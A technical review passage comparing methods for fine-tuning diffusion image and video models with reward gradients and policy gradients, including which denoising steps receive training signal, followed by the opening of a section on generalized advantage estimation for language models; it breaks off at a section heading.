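Clark and colleagues developed DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An update of DRaFT-K works as follows:

1. The program draws a prompt and some random noise, and the model denoises it in 50 steps.
2. When K steps remain, a stop-gradient turns the current image into a constant.
3. A decoder expands the result into pixels (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image), and a reward model scores it.
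4. The program carries the derivative of the score back through the reward model, the decoder and the last K steps.
5. It updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

The added weights use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An original layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and the adapted layer computes $Wx + BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W$ has a million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have 64,000 at the rank of 32 used in the main runs. The same $B$ and $A$ act at every denoising step, and switching them off restores the original model.

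ReFL, the older method, stops at a random step and scores a prediction of the finished image. Suppose the current image is $x = \alpha \cdot \text{clean} + \sigma \cdot \text{noise}$, and the network estimates the noise as $\hat\epsilon$. The predicted clean image is then

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \sigma\hat\epsilon}{\alpha}.$$

The reward gradient passes only through that one use of the network. One reason to stop late is that dividing by α can magnify errors in the noise estimate. At α = 0.1, any such error is about ten times larger in the predicted image, but near the end α is close to 1. The version Clark and colleagues tested stops somewhere in the last 20 of 50 steps. If it always stopped at the last step, it would be the same as DRaFT-1.

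The low-variance variant, DRaFT-LV, also trains only the last step. It makes several copies of the finished image, adds a little fresh noise to each, denoises them and sums the reward gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 while using roughly 10% more computation. The extra copies reduce the variance of the gradient, but the early steps still receive no gradient.

### The 2023 ablation

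Clark and colleagues trained each version for 10,000 updates on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a model that predicts which images people prefer for a given prompt. They then scored images for test prompts with the same model.

| Training | Mean HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2695 |
| K = 1 | 0.3467 |
| K = 5 | 0.3500 |
| K = 10 | 0.3431 |
| K = 30 | 0.3116 |
| K = 50 (all steps) | 0.3033 |
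| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

Training through the last step alone produced 96% of the gain achieved with K = 5, while training through all 50 steps produced 42%. A second reward, an aesthetics predictor, gave a similar pattern, and results worsened as K rose above 10.

The most likely cause is exploding gradients, since gradient norms grew with K. Clark and colleagues tested this by *clipping*, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. They tried limits from 0.001 to 1,000. At K = 50, the tightest limit helped substantially and the loosest hindered training, while at K = 1 the limit made almost no difference. But clipping did not fully close the gap, possibly because it doesn't change a gradient's direction, which a few erratic images can still dominate.

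Another experiment suggests that the problem is the long chain of derivatives, rather than training early steps as such. Clark and colleagues trained a critic to predict the final reward from the image after each step, and trained each step using the derivative of that prediction, which gave every step a signal without a long chain. This method beat full backpropagation but not the truncated versions, and the critic's predictions were poor at early steps.

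The one-step gradient was also nearly at right angles to the gradients for K above 30. If the average gradients were also nearly at right angles, the relative bias would exceed 1, and the convergence guarantee of Aicher and colleagues would no longer apply. But random vectors with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so two very noisy gradients can be too, even if their averages agree. The angle alone can't distinguish bias in the short gradient from noise in the long one.

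The ablation measures how well each method raises the reward it trains on, which is not quite the same as image quality. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on PickScore, a different preference model, its HPSv2 score rose only to 0.2875, a gain less than a quarter as large as when it was trained on HPSv2 directly. Some of that larger gain may be specific to HPSv2. They did not report this check for K = 50, so the table doesn't show whether its lower score also meant less over-optimization. All versions had the same number of updates, and K = 50 might have caught up in a longer run, but that would have taken much more compute.

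### Switching the trained weights on and off

The switching test described earlier showed that training a model through only its last step also changes its behaviour at earlier steps, because the steps share weights. Clark and colleagues had to switch on the added weights for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps before the images changed substantially.

The test is much weaker evidence that the early steps changed in the direction the reward favoured. Clark and colleagues judged the images by eye and reported no reward scores for the different switching points. An image can also become more colourful or detailed without any improvement in what the early steps determine, such as where the objects go.

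Last-step training may also improve content. A DRaFT-LV model trained on a mixture of rewards, two of which measure how well an image matches its prompt, almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The original model followed it less than half the time. This looks like the carry-over in the two-step example, where an early step improves without receiving any credit, but the evidence comes from a single prompt.

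Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar switching test in *ImageReFL*, scoring quality and diversity. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL, using gradients from the last 10 of 40 steps, then generated images with the original model for the early steps and the tuned model for the rest. High quality required the tuned model for about 30 of the 40 steps, though only the last 10 had received a gradient. They updated the network's own weights rather than a low-rank addition, so the spread to earlier steps does not depend on LoRA.

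The test also suggests that fine-tuning changed the early steps in some unwanted ways. Using the original model for the first 10 steps made the images noticeably more diverse without visibly reducing their quality. The tuned weights had apparently narrowed early choices, such as composition and pose, with little benefit.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest that late steps trained with ReFL never learn to raise the reward fully on their own, because the tuned model generates the whole trajectory during training and its early steps have already moved the image towards a high reward. Their own method therefore starts most training runs from a real image with noise added, which the tuned model has not yet influenced. With this method, they needed the tuned model for only 10 of the 40 steps to match or exceed ReFL's quality. The method also adds a loss that keeps the model close to ordinary denoising,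 so the change in starting images may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the result in switching tests comes from giving the late steps unfamiliar images. A tuned step that looks weak after an untuned start might have learned to do more if training had included such starts.

### A video model that gained from longer gradients

*Diffusion-DRF* fine-tunes Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. A frozen vision-language model answers questions about whether each generated video matches the prompt, obeys physics and looks clean. Training adjusts the video model to make the reference answers more likely. Evaluation uses a separate benchmark, VBench-2.0, whose overall score is the average of five categories.

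| | Original | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 53.79 | 52.95 | 52.45 | 52.75 | 54.58 |
| Common sense | 55.52 | 52.93 | 57.24 | 58.11 | 56.96 |
| Controllability | 26.59 | 25.45 | 27.45 | 27.52 | 27.98 |
| Human fidelity | 80.65 | 79.49 | 78.50 | 80.80 | 80.51 |
| Physics | 48.40 | 54.99 | 56.18 | 56.09 | 56.85 |
| **Overall** | **52.99** | **53.16** | **54.36** | **55.05** | **55.38** |
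| Memory (gigabytes) | – | 56 | 63 | 69 | 75 |

The gains from each extra step were 1.20, 0.69 and 0.33 points. Three runs at K = 4 with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.26, so two single runs would typically differ by about 0.37 by chance. The last gain and the 0.17-point advantage of K = 1 over the original model are both smaller than that.

The categories show what the overall score hides. At K = 1 the physics score had already risen by 6.6 points, most of the 8.5 it gained at K = 4, but the other four categories had fallen. The longer gradient mainly recovered those losses, with common sense improving by 4 points and controllability by 2.5 between K = 1 and K = 4. Last-step training had changed the videos considerably, but it gained in one respect and lost in others. (The separate category scores are probably noisier than the overall score, so small differences between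 them mean little.)

### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation is that the experiments covered different ranges of K. *Diffusion-DRF* tested only one to four steps, and the DRaFT scores also rose slightly between K = 1 and K = 5. The large drops came at K = 30 and K = 50, where the chain of derivatives is many times longer. The video experiment didn't test values that large, so it can't show whether its gains would continue, level off or reverse.

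Steps also differ in size from one setup to another. The video model denoises in 25 steps during training, so four steps are 16% of the trajectory, the same share as eight steps in DRaFT. Its sampler also has a "shift" setting of 5, which puts most of the steps in the noisy part of the process. By the standard formula for that setting, the last step starts at a noise level of about 0.17, where 1 is pure noise, and the last four start at about 0.49. With K = 4, the gradient therefore reaches back to a video that is still about half noise, when more than fine detail may still be undecided.

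The evaluations also differ. Clark and colleagues scored their models with the reward they had trained on, while VBench-2.0 is separate from the video model's reward. If training with a one-step gradient mostly produces surface changes that raise the reward, a model could score very well on its training reward and poorly on a separate benchmark. This would explain why K = 1 captured nearly all of the available gain in one experiment and almost none in the other. But the rewards differ too. HPSv2 gives one overall preference score, whereas the vision-language model answers separate questions about objects, actions and motion, which may be harder to change in late steps.

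Stability probably matters too. *Diffusion-DRF* reports its main result from update 1,500 and says the model collapses after about 3,000, while DRaFT trained for 10,000 updates with far fewer trainable weights. The gradient problem also varies between models in size and even direction. In Tan and colleagues' human-movement model, the links between steps shrank instead of growing. The best K for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore a poor guide to the best K elsewhere. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to vary K over the whole trajectory of one model and score every version on an independent benchmark.

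### Giving every step a signal

Other methods avoid the choice of K by giving early steps a signal without backpropagating through the full chain in the usual way. One option is to keep the signal and simplify the chain. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, first generate an image without storing anything for the backward pass except the intermediate images and the network's outputs. They then rerun the network at a chosen set of steps $A$, which can lie anywhere in the trajectory. In the simplest of their three variants, the gradient is

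$$\sum_{i \in A} h_i \left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_{i-1}, i)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla R(x_T).$$

This is the full pathwise formula without the factor $\partial x_T/\partial x_i$. It treats a change at each chosen step as if it would reach the finished image unaltered, so the gradient can't explode through a product of links. This biases the gradient, because later steps do respond to such changes. A second variant restores part of that response by letting some of the gradient cross one link. On three recent image models, the variants beat earlier reward-gradient methods on most measures.

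*Adjoint matching* keeps the later steps' response but separates it from the weight update. Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, describe its goal as a new distribution of images,

$$p^\star(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)},$$

in which an image's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward $r(x)$. Let time run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished image). Let $b$ be the original model's drift, the direction in which it moves the image, and let $u$ be the correction that fine-tuning adds. The sampler also adds random noise of strength $\sigma(t)$. After generating an image, the program starts from the reward gradient and works backwards along the trajectory:

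$$a(1) = -\nabla r(X_1), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\nabla b(X_t, t)^{\top} a(t).$$

The vector $a(t)$, called the adjoint, estimates how a small change at time $t$ would affect the final result if the original model carried out the remaining steps. The program then trains the correction at every time to match its own target, by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \left\| u(X_t,t) + \sigma(t)\,a(t) \right\|^2 dt.$$

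It treats the images and the adjoints as fixed data, so it can process one step at a time, as a policy gradient does. The method targets exactly the right distribution only if the sampler adds enough noise to make the finished image statistically independent of the starting noise.

The adjoint still passes through a long chain, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove a limit on its size when the original distribution has a single, well-rounded peak. In a simple flow-matching model with unit scales, the adjoint at time $t$ is at most

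$$\frac{t}{(1-t)^2 + t^2}$$

times as long as the reward gradient. This ratio is never more than about 1.2, and it falls to 0.12 a tenth of the way through. The training target multiplies the adjoint by $\sigma(t)$, which is largest near the noise. After that multiplication, the limit is about 0.52 at $t = 0.1$, 1.41 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.52 again at $t = 0.9$, so the limit is no lower for early steps than for late ones. Real image distributions have many peaks, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues argue that the result roughly holds while a trajectory stays near one of them.

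Adjoint matching takes a lot of computation, which *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes to the noisy simulation that generates each image and the backward simulation that computes its adjoints. Policy-gradient methods need no backward simulation, but many require 12 to 24 images per prompt, while a method that uses the reward's gradient can learn from one.

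Some methods use less compute by training on finished images with noise added back. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) generates an image with any ordinary sampler, mixes it with fresh noise at a chosen level and trains the network there, using the reward's value instead of its gradient. This allows training at every noise level without a backward simulation. The method relies on an approximation that is exact at the start of training but only in special cases later. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) places it in a family of methods reported to train up to about 50 times as fast as those that treat each denoising step as a separate choice. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds known noise to clean images, but it uses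 the reward's gradient. It is designed to avoid the poor one-jump predictions that ReFL would make at early steps.

| Method | Steps that receive a signal | Main weakness of the signal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | All | Can explode or vanish | Memory or recomputation for the whole chain |
| DRaFT-K | Last K | Nothing for earlier steps | Grows with K |
| ReFL | One random late step | Scores a prediction, not the finished image | Low |
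| Simplest variant of Wang and colleagues | A chosen few, early or late | Ignores how later steps respond | One extra network run per chosen step |
| Policy gradient | Usually all | Noisy, especially at late steps | Many images per prompt |
| Adjoint matching | All | Assumes the original model takes the later steps | A backward simulation for each image |
| Reinforce Adjoint Matching | All noise levels | Approximate once training has begun | Low |

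Tests by Lee and colleagues on a two-dimensional problem, where they could calculate the correct answer, help explain why a biased method such as DRaFT-K can still do well. With a limited computing budget, a slightly biased estimate was sometimes more accurate than the least biased one, because it could have much less noise.

Lee and colleagues also warn that the usual tests can hide bias at early steps. Most evaluations of methods that score one-jump predictions had used aesthetic rewards or prompts that specify little content. When Lee and colleagues trained three of these methods on prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that checks for the right objects, numbers and positions, performance dropped sharply. The methods had given little weight to the early steps, where much of that content takes shape.

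## Experiments on image generators: which properties need early steps to be trained

The drop on GenEval fits a common account of denoising, in which early steps determine an image's composition and late steps determine its texture. If this account is right, a method that trains only late steps should do well on rewards that depend on texture and fail on rewards that depend on composition.

### What early and late steps decide

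Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, derive this order from the statistics of photographs. Any image is a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while random noise has the same amount at all of them. In a flow-matching model, an unfinished image is a mixture of the clean image, with weight $1-s$, and noise, with weight $s$. The ratio of signal to noise at frequency $k$ is then

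$$\text{SNR}(k) = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^2 \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}},$$

where α sets how quickly the energy of photographs falls with frequency. With α = 2, a typical value, a pattern rises above the noise when $s$ drops below $1/(1+k)$. That happens at a noise level of 0.91 for a broad pattern with $k = 0.1$, but only at 0.09 for a fine one with $k = 10$. (The units make signal and noise equal at $k = 1$ when the mixture is half noise.)

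Early and late steps both affect colour. The colour of a large object is a broad pattern, so the formula assigns it to early steps. But Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, count colour among the details that late steps refine. Savani and colleagues give a wrongly coloured object as an example of an early mistake that later steps can correct.

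Savani and colleagues also used PickScore to estimate the final reward after every step for 256 GenEval prompts. The estimate changed most at early steps, but they averaged the absolute changes, so part of the effect may be error in the early estimates.

*ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) compared seven rewards by taking images from a stronger generator, adding noise to them at a series of levels, and having Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium finish each noisy image 16 times. If the average score rises sharply between one noise level and the next cleaner one, whatever the reward measures must be largely settled around those levels. For GenEval, a reward that checks whether requested text is legible, and the preference model ImageReward, most of the rise came at the noisy end. For PickScore, HPSv2, an aesthetics predictor and CLIPScore (which measures how well an image matches its prompt),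 the rise was spread almost evenly over the steps. Chen and colleagues had expected aesthetic rewards to become informative only near the end. The results suggest that late-step training can affect part of what these last four rewards measure, but much less of what GenEval measures.

### DRTune and the symmetry test

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained early steps directly with Deep Reward Tuning, or DRTune. This is the method mentioned earlier that blocks the derivative at the network's input but not through the rescaling of the image:

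$$x_i = a_i\,x_{i-1} + b_i\,\epsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_{i-1}), i) + c_i\,z_i.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are fixed numbers, $z_i$ is fresh random noise and sg is the stop-gradient. Each link in the chain is now just the number $a_i$, and the gradient becomes

$$\sum_{i \in A} b_i \left(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T} a_j\right) \left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_{i-1}, i)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla R(x_T).$$

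The program can skip the backward pass for every step outside the set $A$. In the main experiment, each update trained five of the 50 steps, spaced ten apart from a random start (for example, steps 4, 14, 24, 34 and 44). In a flow-matching sampler, every $a_i$ is 1, and the formula becomes Wang and colleagues' simplest variant.

This gradient is also incomplete, because it leaves out how an early change affects the network's later predictions, but it provides some signal to every stage of the trajectory.

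Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven rewards and gave every method the same computing budget, two hours on four A100 graphics processors. Four of the rewards were learned predictors: HPS v2.1, PickScore, an aesthetics predictor and CLIPScore. The other three work as follows:

- *Symmetry error* is the difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the pixel values so that a blank picture doesn't win. Wu and colleagues added CLIPScore during this training to keep the images relevant to their prompts.
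- *Compression error* measures how much JPEG compression changes the image.
- *Book detection* is the highest confidence with which an object detector finds a book. The prompts ask for books, and training tries to remove them.

| Reward | ReFL, last 10 steps | ReFL, last 20 steps | DRaFT-LV | DRaFT-10 | AlignProp | DRTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (higher is better) | 39.18 | 39.43 | 39.02 | 37.62 | 34.04 | 40.63 |
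| PickScore (higher) | 0.2488 | 0.2491 | 0.2477 | 0.2456 | 0.2297 | 0.2492 |
| Aesthetics (higher) | 9.585 | 9.911 | 9.615 | 8.317 | 6.627 | 10.360 |
| CLIPScore (higher) | 0.3771 | 0.3844 | 0.3613 | 0.3707 | 0.3580 | 0.3856 |
| Symmetry error (lower) | 0.7512 | 0.7328 | 0.7648 | 0.7250 | 0.7840 | 0.0551 |
| Compression error (lower) | 0.0057 | 0.0043 | 0.0088 | 0.0073 | 0.0097 | 0.0038 |
| Book detection (lower) | 0.0029 | 0.0021 | 0.1024 | 0.0050 | 0.9266 | 0.0001 |

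DRTune's symmetry error was 13 times lower than the next best method's. Making a picture symmetrical usually requires moving whole objects, which a few late steps can't do. In terms of the two-step generator, late-step training stalled, and its changes to the shared weights did not lead to symmetrical layouts.

On the learned predictors, the best late-step method, ReFL over the last 20 steps, came within 3% of DRTune on HPS v2.1 and nearly matched it on PickScore and CLIPScore. DRTune had a clearer lead in aesthetics, but its score of 10.36 is above the predictor's nominal range of 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that an over-optimized model can earn a very high aesthetic score while its images get worse, so this lead may not mean better images.

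Both versions of ReFL and DRaFT-10 brought the book detector's confidence almost to zero. This doesn't fit the simple account, because whether a picture contains books seems to be a matter of content, which early steps should settle. Late-step training may have carried over to the early steps, or the late steps may have altered the books just enough to escape detection, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

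Training early steps was not enough on its own either. Prabhudesai and colleagues' AlignProp backpropagates from the finished image to a randomly chosen step. It trains half the steps on average, including early ones, yet it scored worst on all seven rewards. Its updates are slow, so it completes fewer of them in two hours, and its gradient passes through the full link between steps, including the network's input. Wu and colleagues found that gradient norms grew rapidly once the chain reached about 15 steps, and that blocking the gradient at the network's input prevented this. With that block, AlignProp reached a similar reward in about half as many updates, and full backpropagation began to improve, whereas it had failed to learn without the block.

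DRTune therefore differs from the late-step methods both in which steps it trains and in how stable its gradient is. A version of DRTune that trained only the last five steps would separate the effects of these two differences, but Wu and colleagues do not report one. Still, the late-step methods learned most of the other rewards using their own gradients, so their failure on symmetry is more likely due to the lack of early training.

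### Direct-Align and hacking at late steps

The choice of steps may also affect how a model games its reward. Shen and colleagues, working at Tencent, tested this with a method called Direct-Align. It starts from a finished image $x$ and mixes in known noise $\epsilon$ to reach any chosen noise level $s$, giving a noisy image $x_s$. To recover the picture, the program uses the network's estimate for only a small share $\delta$ of the noise, and the noise it already knows for the rest:

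$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_s - \delta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_s, s) - (s - \delta)\,\epsilon}{1 - s}.$$

At a noise level of 0.95, ReFL's one-jump prediction would multiply any error in the noise estimate by 0.95/0.05, or 19. With $\delta = 0.025$, one of the values that Shen and colleagues illustrate, Direct-Align multiplies that error by 0.5. The reward model therefore receives a nearly clean picture even at the noisiest steps. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* uses the same technique to train all noise levels equally often.

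The drawback is that the picture's layout is complete before training begins, so the early signal is mostly about small adjustments to one given image and much less about the choice between layouts.

Shen and colleagues trained three versions of FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, on PickScore. One version trained on the noisiest 25% of noise levels, another on the cleanest 25% (the late steps), and the third on the whole range. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three images and marked the worst as hacked if it looked oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked the version trained only on late steps most often, but the version trained on the whole range also had a considerable hacking rate.

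Annotators marked only the worst of three images, so the result ranks the versions but does not show how bad each one was. Shen and colleagues also do not report how much each version's PickScore rose. A version that changed less would look less hacked, regardless of which steps were trained.

Their main comparison weakens the case further. They used HPSv2.1 as the training reward, and trained annotators graded the images for 500 prompts. The last two columns give the share of images that received the top grade.

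| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| DanceGRPO (a policy-gradient method) | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Direct-Align with a relative reward | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% |

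DRaFT-LV trains only the last step, yet it kept the original model's realism and gained more on the training reward than Direct-Align did. Direct-Align also trains early steps, and its images looked less realistic than the original model's. Among the methods trained with the ordinary reward, though, Direct-Align lost the least on GenEval. It also scored highest, sometimes narrowly, on four automatic quality measures it had not trained on, including PickScore and ImageReward.

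The large improvement came from a change to the reward. HPSv2.1 scores an image $x$ by comparing its features $f(x)$ with those of a text. The relative reward compares the same image with two versions of the prompt, one that begins with a wanted quality, such as realism, and one that begins with an unwanted quality. It then subtracts the second score from the first:

$$r(x) = f(x)^{\top}(c_{\text{wanted}} - c_{\text{unwanted}}).$$

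Any feature that the reward model rewards regardless of the text raises both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones, and that reward models often give higher scores to smooth images with little detail. With the relative reward, the share of images with top marks for realism was more than six times as high as with Direct-Align alone, but the HPSv2.1 score was no higher than the original model's, so HPSv2.1 hardly measured realism.

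Training the early steps may still have contributed. Shen and colleagues found that removing early-step training reduced realism and made reward hacking more likely. Removing a discount that reduces the weight of late steps also made images oversaturated.

### Finer credit under policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods for images usually give every denoising step equal credit, which can reward mistakes. If an early step spoils the composition and later steps repair it, a high final score reinforces both the mistake and the repair.

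Savani and colleagues instead credit each step with the improvement it brings. After step $i$, their program finishes the image with five quick steps that add no noise and scores the result, $r_i$. The step's gain is

$$g_i = r_i - r_{i-1}.$$

The gains over a whole trajectory add up to $r_T - r_0$. All images in a group start from the same noise, so they share $r_0$ and their totals differ only in the final reward. The program also compares gains across all steps together, so the larger early gains keep their greater weight. Training was slower when Savani and colleagues rescaled the gains separately at each step.

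The method was tested by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and evaluating it on GenEval, with Flow-GRPO, which gives every step equal credit, as the baseline. With a standard level of prompt guidance (how strongly the prompt steers the image), the overall score was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the baseline. Counting improved from 0.64 to 0.70 and position from 0.24 to 0.29, the two categories where better early decisions should help most. Colours and the matching of attributes to objects did not change. With prompt guidance switched off, both methods scored 0.60 overall and were almost identical in every category, so the advantage depends on the guidance setting.

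A step's gain excludes the later gains it makes possible, so this method would undervalue steps whose benefit comes later if $r_i$ predicted the final reward poorly. Savani and colleagues tried adding later gains, discounted by 0.95 per step, and saw no significant benefit. They did not train on $r_i$ itself because that would favour good intermediate predictions over a good final image. EasyTune, the human-movement method of Tan and colleagues, does reward each unfinished output directly. It trained 7.3 times as fast as backpropagation through all 50 steps and needed less than a third of the additional memory.

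Chen and colleagues' method, ReCAST, trains on four rewards at once and gives each more weight at the steps where they measured it to be most informative, while keeping the total weight equal at every step. When GenEval was one of the four, ReCAST moved much of GenEval's weight to the early steps. Across 15 pairs of runs, the average GenEval score was 0.874 with ReCAST and 0.873 with constant weights. Weighting GenEval more heavily at early steps therefore did not help the model learn composition, at least when every step already received some of the GenEval reward.

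ReCAST may have reduced the side effects. HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, scored the original model's images at 9.19. The score fell to 8.02 with constant weights and to 8.58 with ReCAST. Three other judges also favoured ReCAST on average, though each preferred it in only 9 or 10 of the 15 pairs.

### The case for skipping some early steps

Researchers disagree about whether to train early steps. Savani and colleagues describe a concurrent method, Granular-GRPO, that trains only the first 8 of 16 steps. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Less, Achieve More* that policy-gradient training works poorly at both ends of the trajectory. They say the image is too chaotic at the start for the final reward to show which choices were good. Near the end, the reward has stopped improving, so training those steps mostly teaches the model to exploit small details.

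Their method, AdaScope, starts training once the match between the predicted image and the prompt changes steadily from step to step, and stops once the reward's rate of change settles. On average it trained from about step 5 to step 32. Adding it to the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues cut the time needed to reach a PickScore of 22 on simple animal prompts from 13.2 hours to 5.37. Each batch took 2.65 minutes instead of 4.55, and these times imply that training also needed fewer batches, about 122 instead of 174. The images also became more varied.

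This is good evidence that a policy gradient doesn't need every step, but weaker evidence against training the early ones. AdaScope skips only about five early steps and also drops the late ones, so most of the benefit may come from dropping the late steps. Yan and colleagues varied the start of a fixed window between steps 0 and 10, and the adaptive window did better, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the first few steps.

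The theoretical argument is also incomplete. Yan and colleagues prove that neighbouring images correlate less strongly at the start of generation than at the end. The outcome is still uncertain early on, which makes it harder to credit a single choice but also leaves more for training to change. Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern of noise, with estimates based only on the reward's value becoming noisier towards the end.

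A second method, from largely the same group, gives the early steps a different reward instead of skipping them. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise, middle steps for the final preference score and for variety, and late steps for staying close to the original model's output. The full method, SGPO, reached a target PickScore in 6.59 hours, compared with 7.69 hours without the early reward and 6.81 hours without the late one. Removing the late reward hurt the match between image and prompt more than removing the early one did, lowering CLIPScore from 0.244 to 0.241.

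Yan and colleagues also compared SGPO with other methods after training each to an aesthetic score of about 6, which makes the comparison fairer than Direct-Align's three-interval test. At that score, SGPO's images were about as varied as the original model's (0.653 and 0.646 on a measure of visual difference), while giving equal credit to every step resulted in 0.601. SGPO also explicitly rewards variety and closeness to the original model, so the choice of steps explains only part of that difference.

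Early steps may look unsuitable for training partly because the final score is a crude signal for them. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a frozen image model to predict which of two noisy images will lead to the preferred result. At a noise level of 0.8, it was more accurate than the other predictors they tested. They used its gradient to set a target for each chosen step, which was the original model's next image shifted slightly towards a higher predicted reward. They report better results than policy-gradient methods, using up to 33 times less computing time. If noisy images already contain usable evidence about the final preference, the main difficulty at early steps is extracting it.

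### How much depends on early training

Symmetry is the only property here that every late-step method clearly failed to learn. The evidence that counting and position need early steps to be trained is moderately strong. Chen and colleagues found that these properties settle early, and finer-grained credit assignment improved them in one of Savani and colleagues' two set-ups. However, neither experiment compared training the early steps with leaving them untrained, and Chen and colleagues gained nothing on GenEval by shifting training weight towards the early steps. For general preference scores and compressibility, late-step training achieved most of the available gain.

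Realism depended much more on the reward than on the steps. With the ordinary reward, each fine-tuned version of FLUX.1-dev earned top marks for 5% to 9% of its images, whichever steps were trained. Changing the reward raised that to 39%. Wu and colleagues found a similar limit when they used DRTune on the larger model Stable Diffusion XL. People preferred the tuned model's images in 69% of comparisons, but its advantage was smallest for photographs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a possible bias in the reward model.

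The two causes can reinforce each other. Late steps can easily produce a red tint, excess brightness and smooth surfaces, so a model trained only on late steps can exploit the reward's biases towards these features even when it can't improve the composition. Training early steps gives the model other ways to raise the score, but the biased reward still favours the same surface changes.

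## Experiments on language models: how far back the final reward reaches

A language model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward. With a policy gradient, how far back that reward reaches depends on the method for computing each token's advantage and on whether a loss mask excludes some tokens from training.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a critic alongside the language model (the *actor*). To keep updates small, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further in the same direction once it has moved about 20% from its value when the token was generated.

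The critic is needed for the advantages. Let $V(s_t)$ be its prediction of the final reward just before token $t$, and let a response of $T$ tokens earn one reward $R$ at the end. The *prediction error* at a token is the change in the prediction, or, at the last token, the gap between the reward and the last prediction:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad (t < T), \qquad \delta_T = R - V(s_T).$$

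An advantage estimate can look any number of tokens ahead. Looking $n$ tokens ahead gives $V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$, which equals the sum of the next $n$ prediction errors because the predictions in between cancel. Looking all the way to the end gives $R - V(s_t)$. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) averages all these estimates. The estimate that looks $n$ tokens ahead has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, where λ is a number from 0 to 1, and the full-length estimate takes whatever weight remains. The error $l$ tokens ahead enters every estimate that looks further than $l$ tokens, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The advantage is therefore

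$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Sorting the same sum by predictions instead of errors shows how much of it comes from the real reward:

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{n-1}\, V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t).$$

The first two terms are a weighted average of the reward and the critic's later predictions, in which the reward has a direct weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$. This weight halves about every 13.5 tokens back from the end at λ = 0.95, and about every 69 tokens at λ = 0.99.

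| Tokens left before the reward | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00005 |

### Credit that passes through the critic

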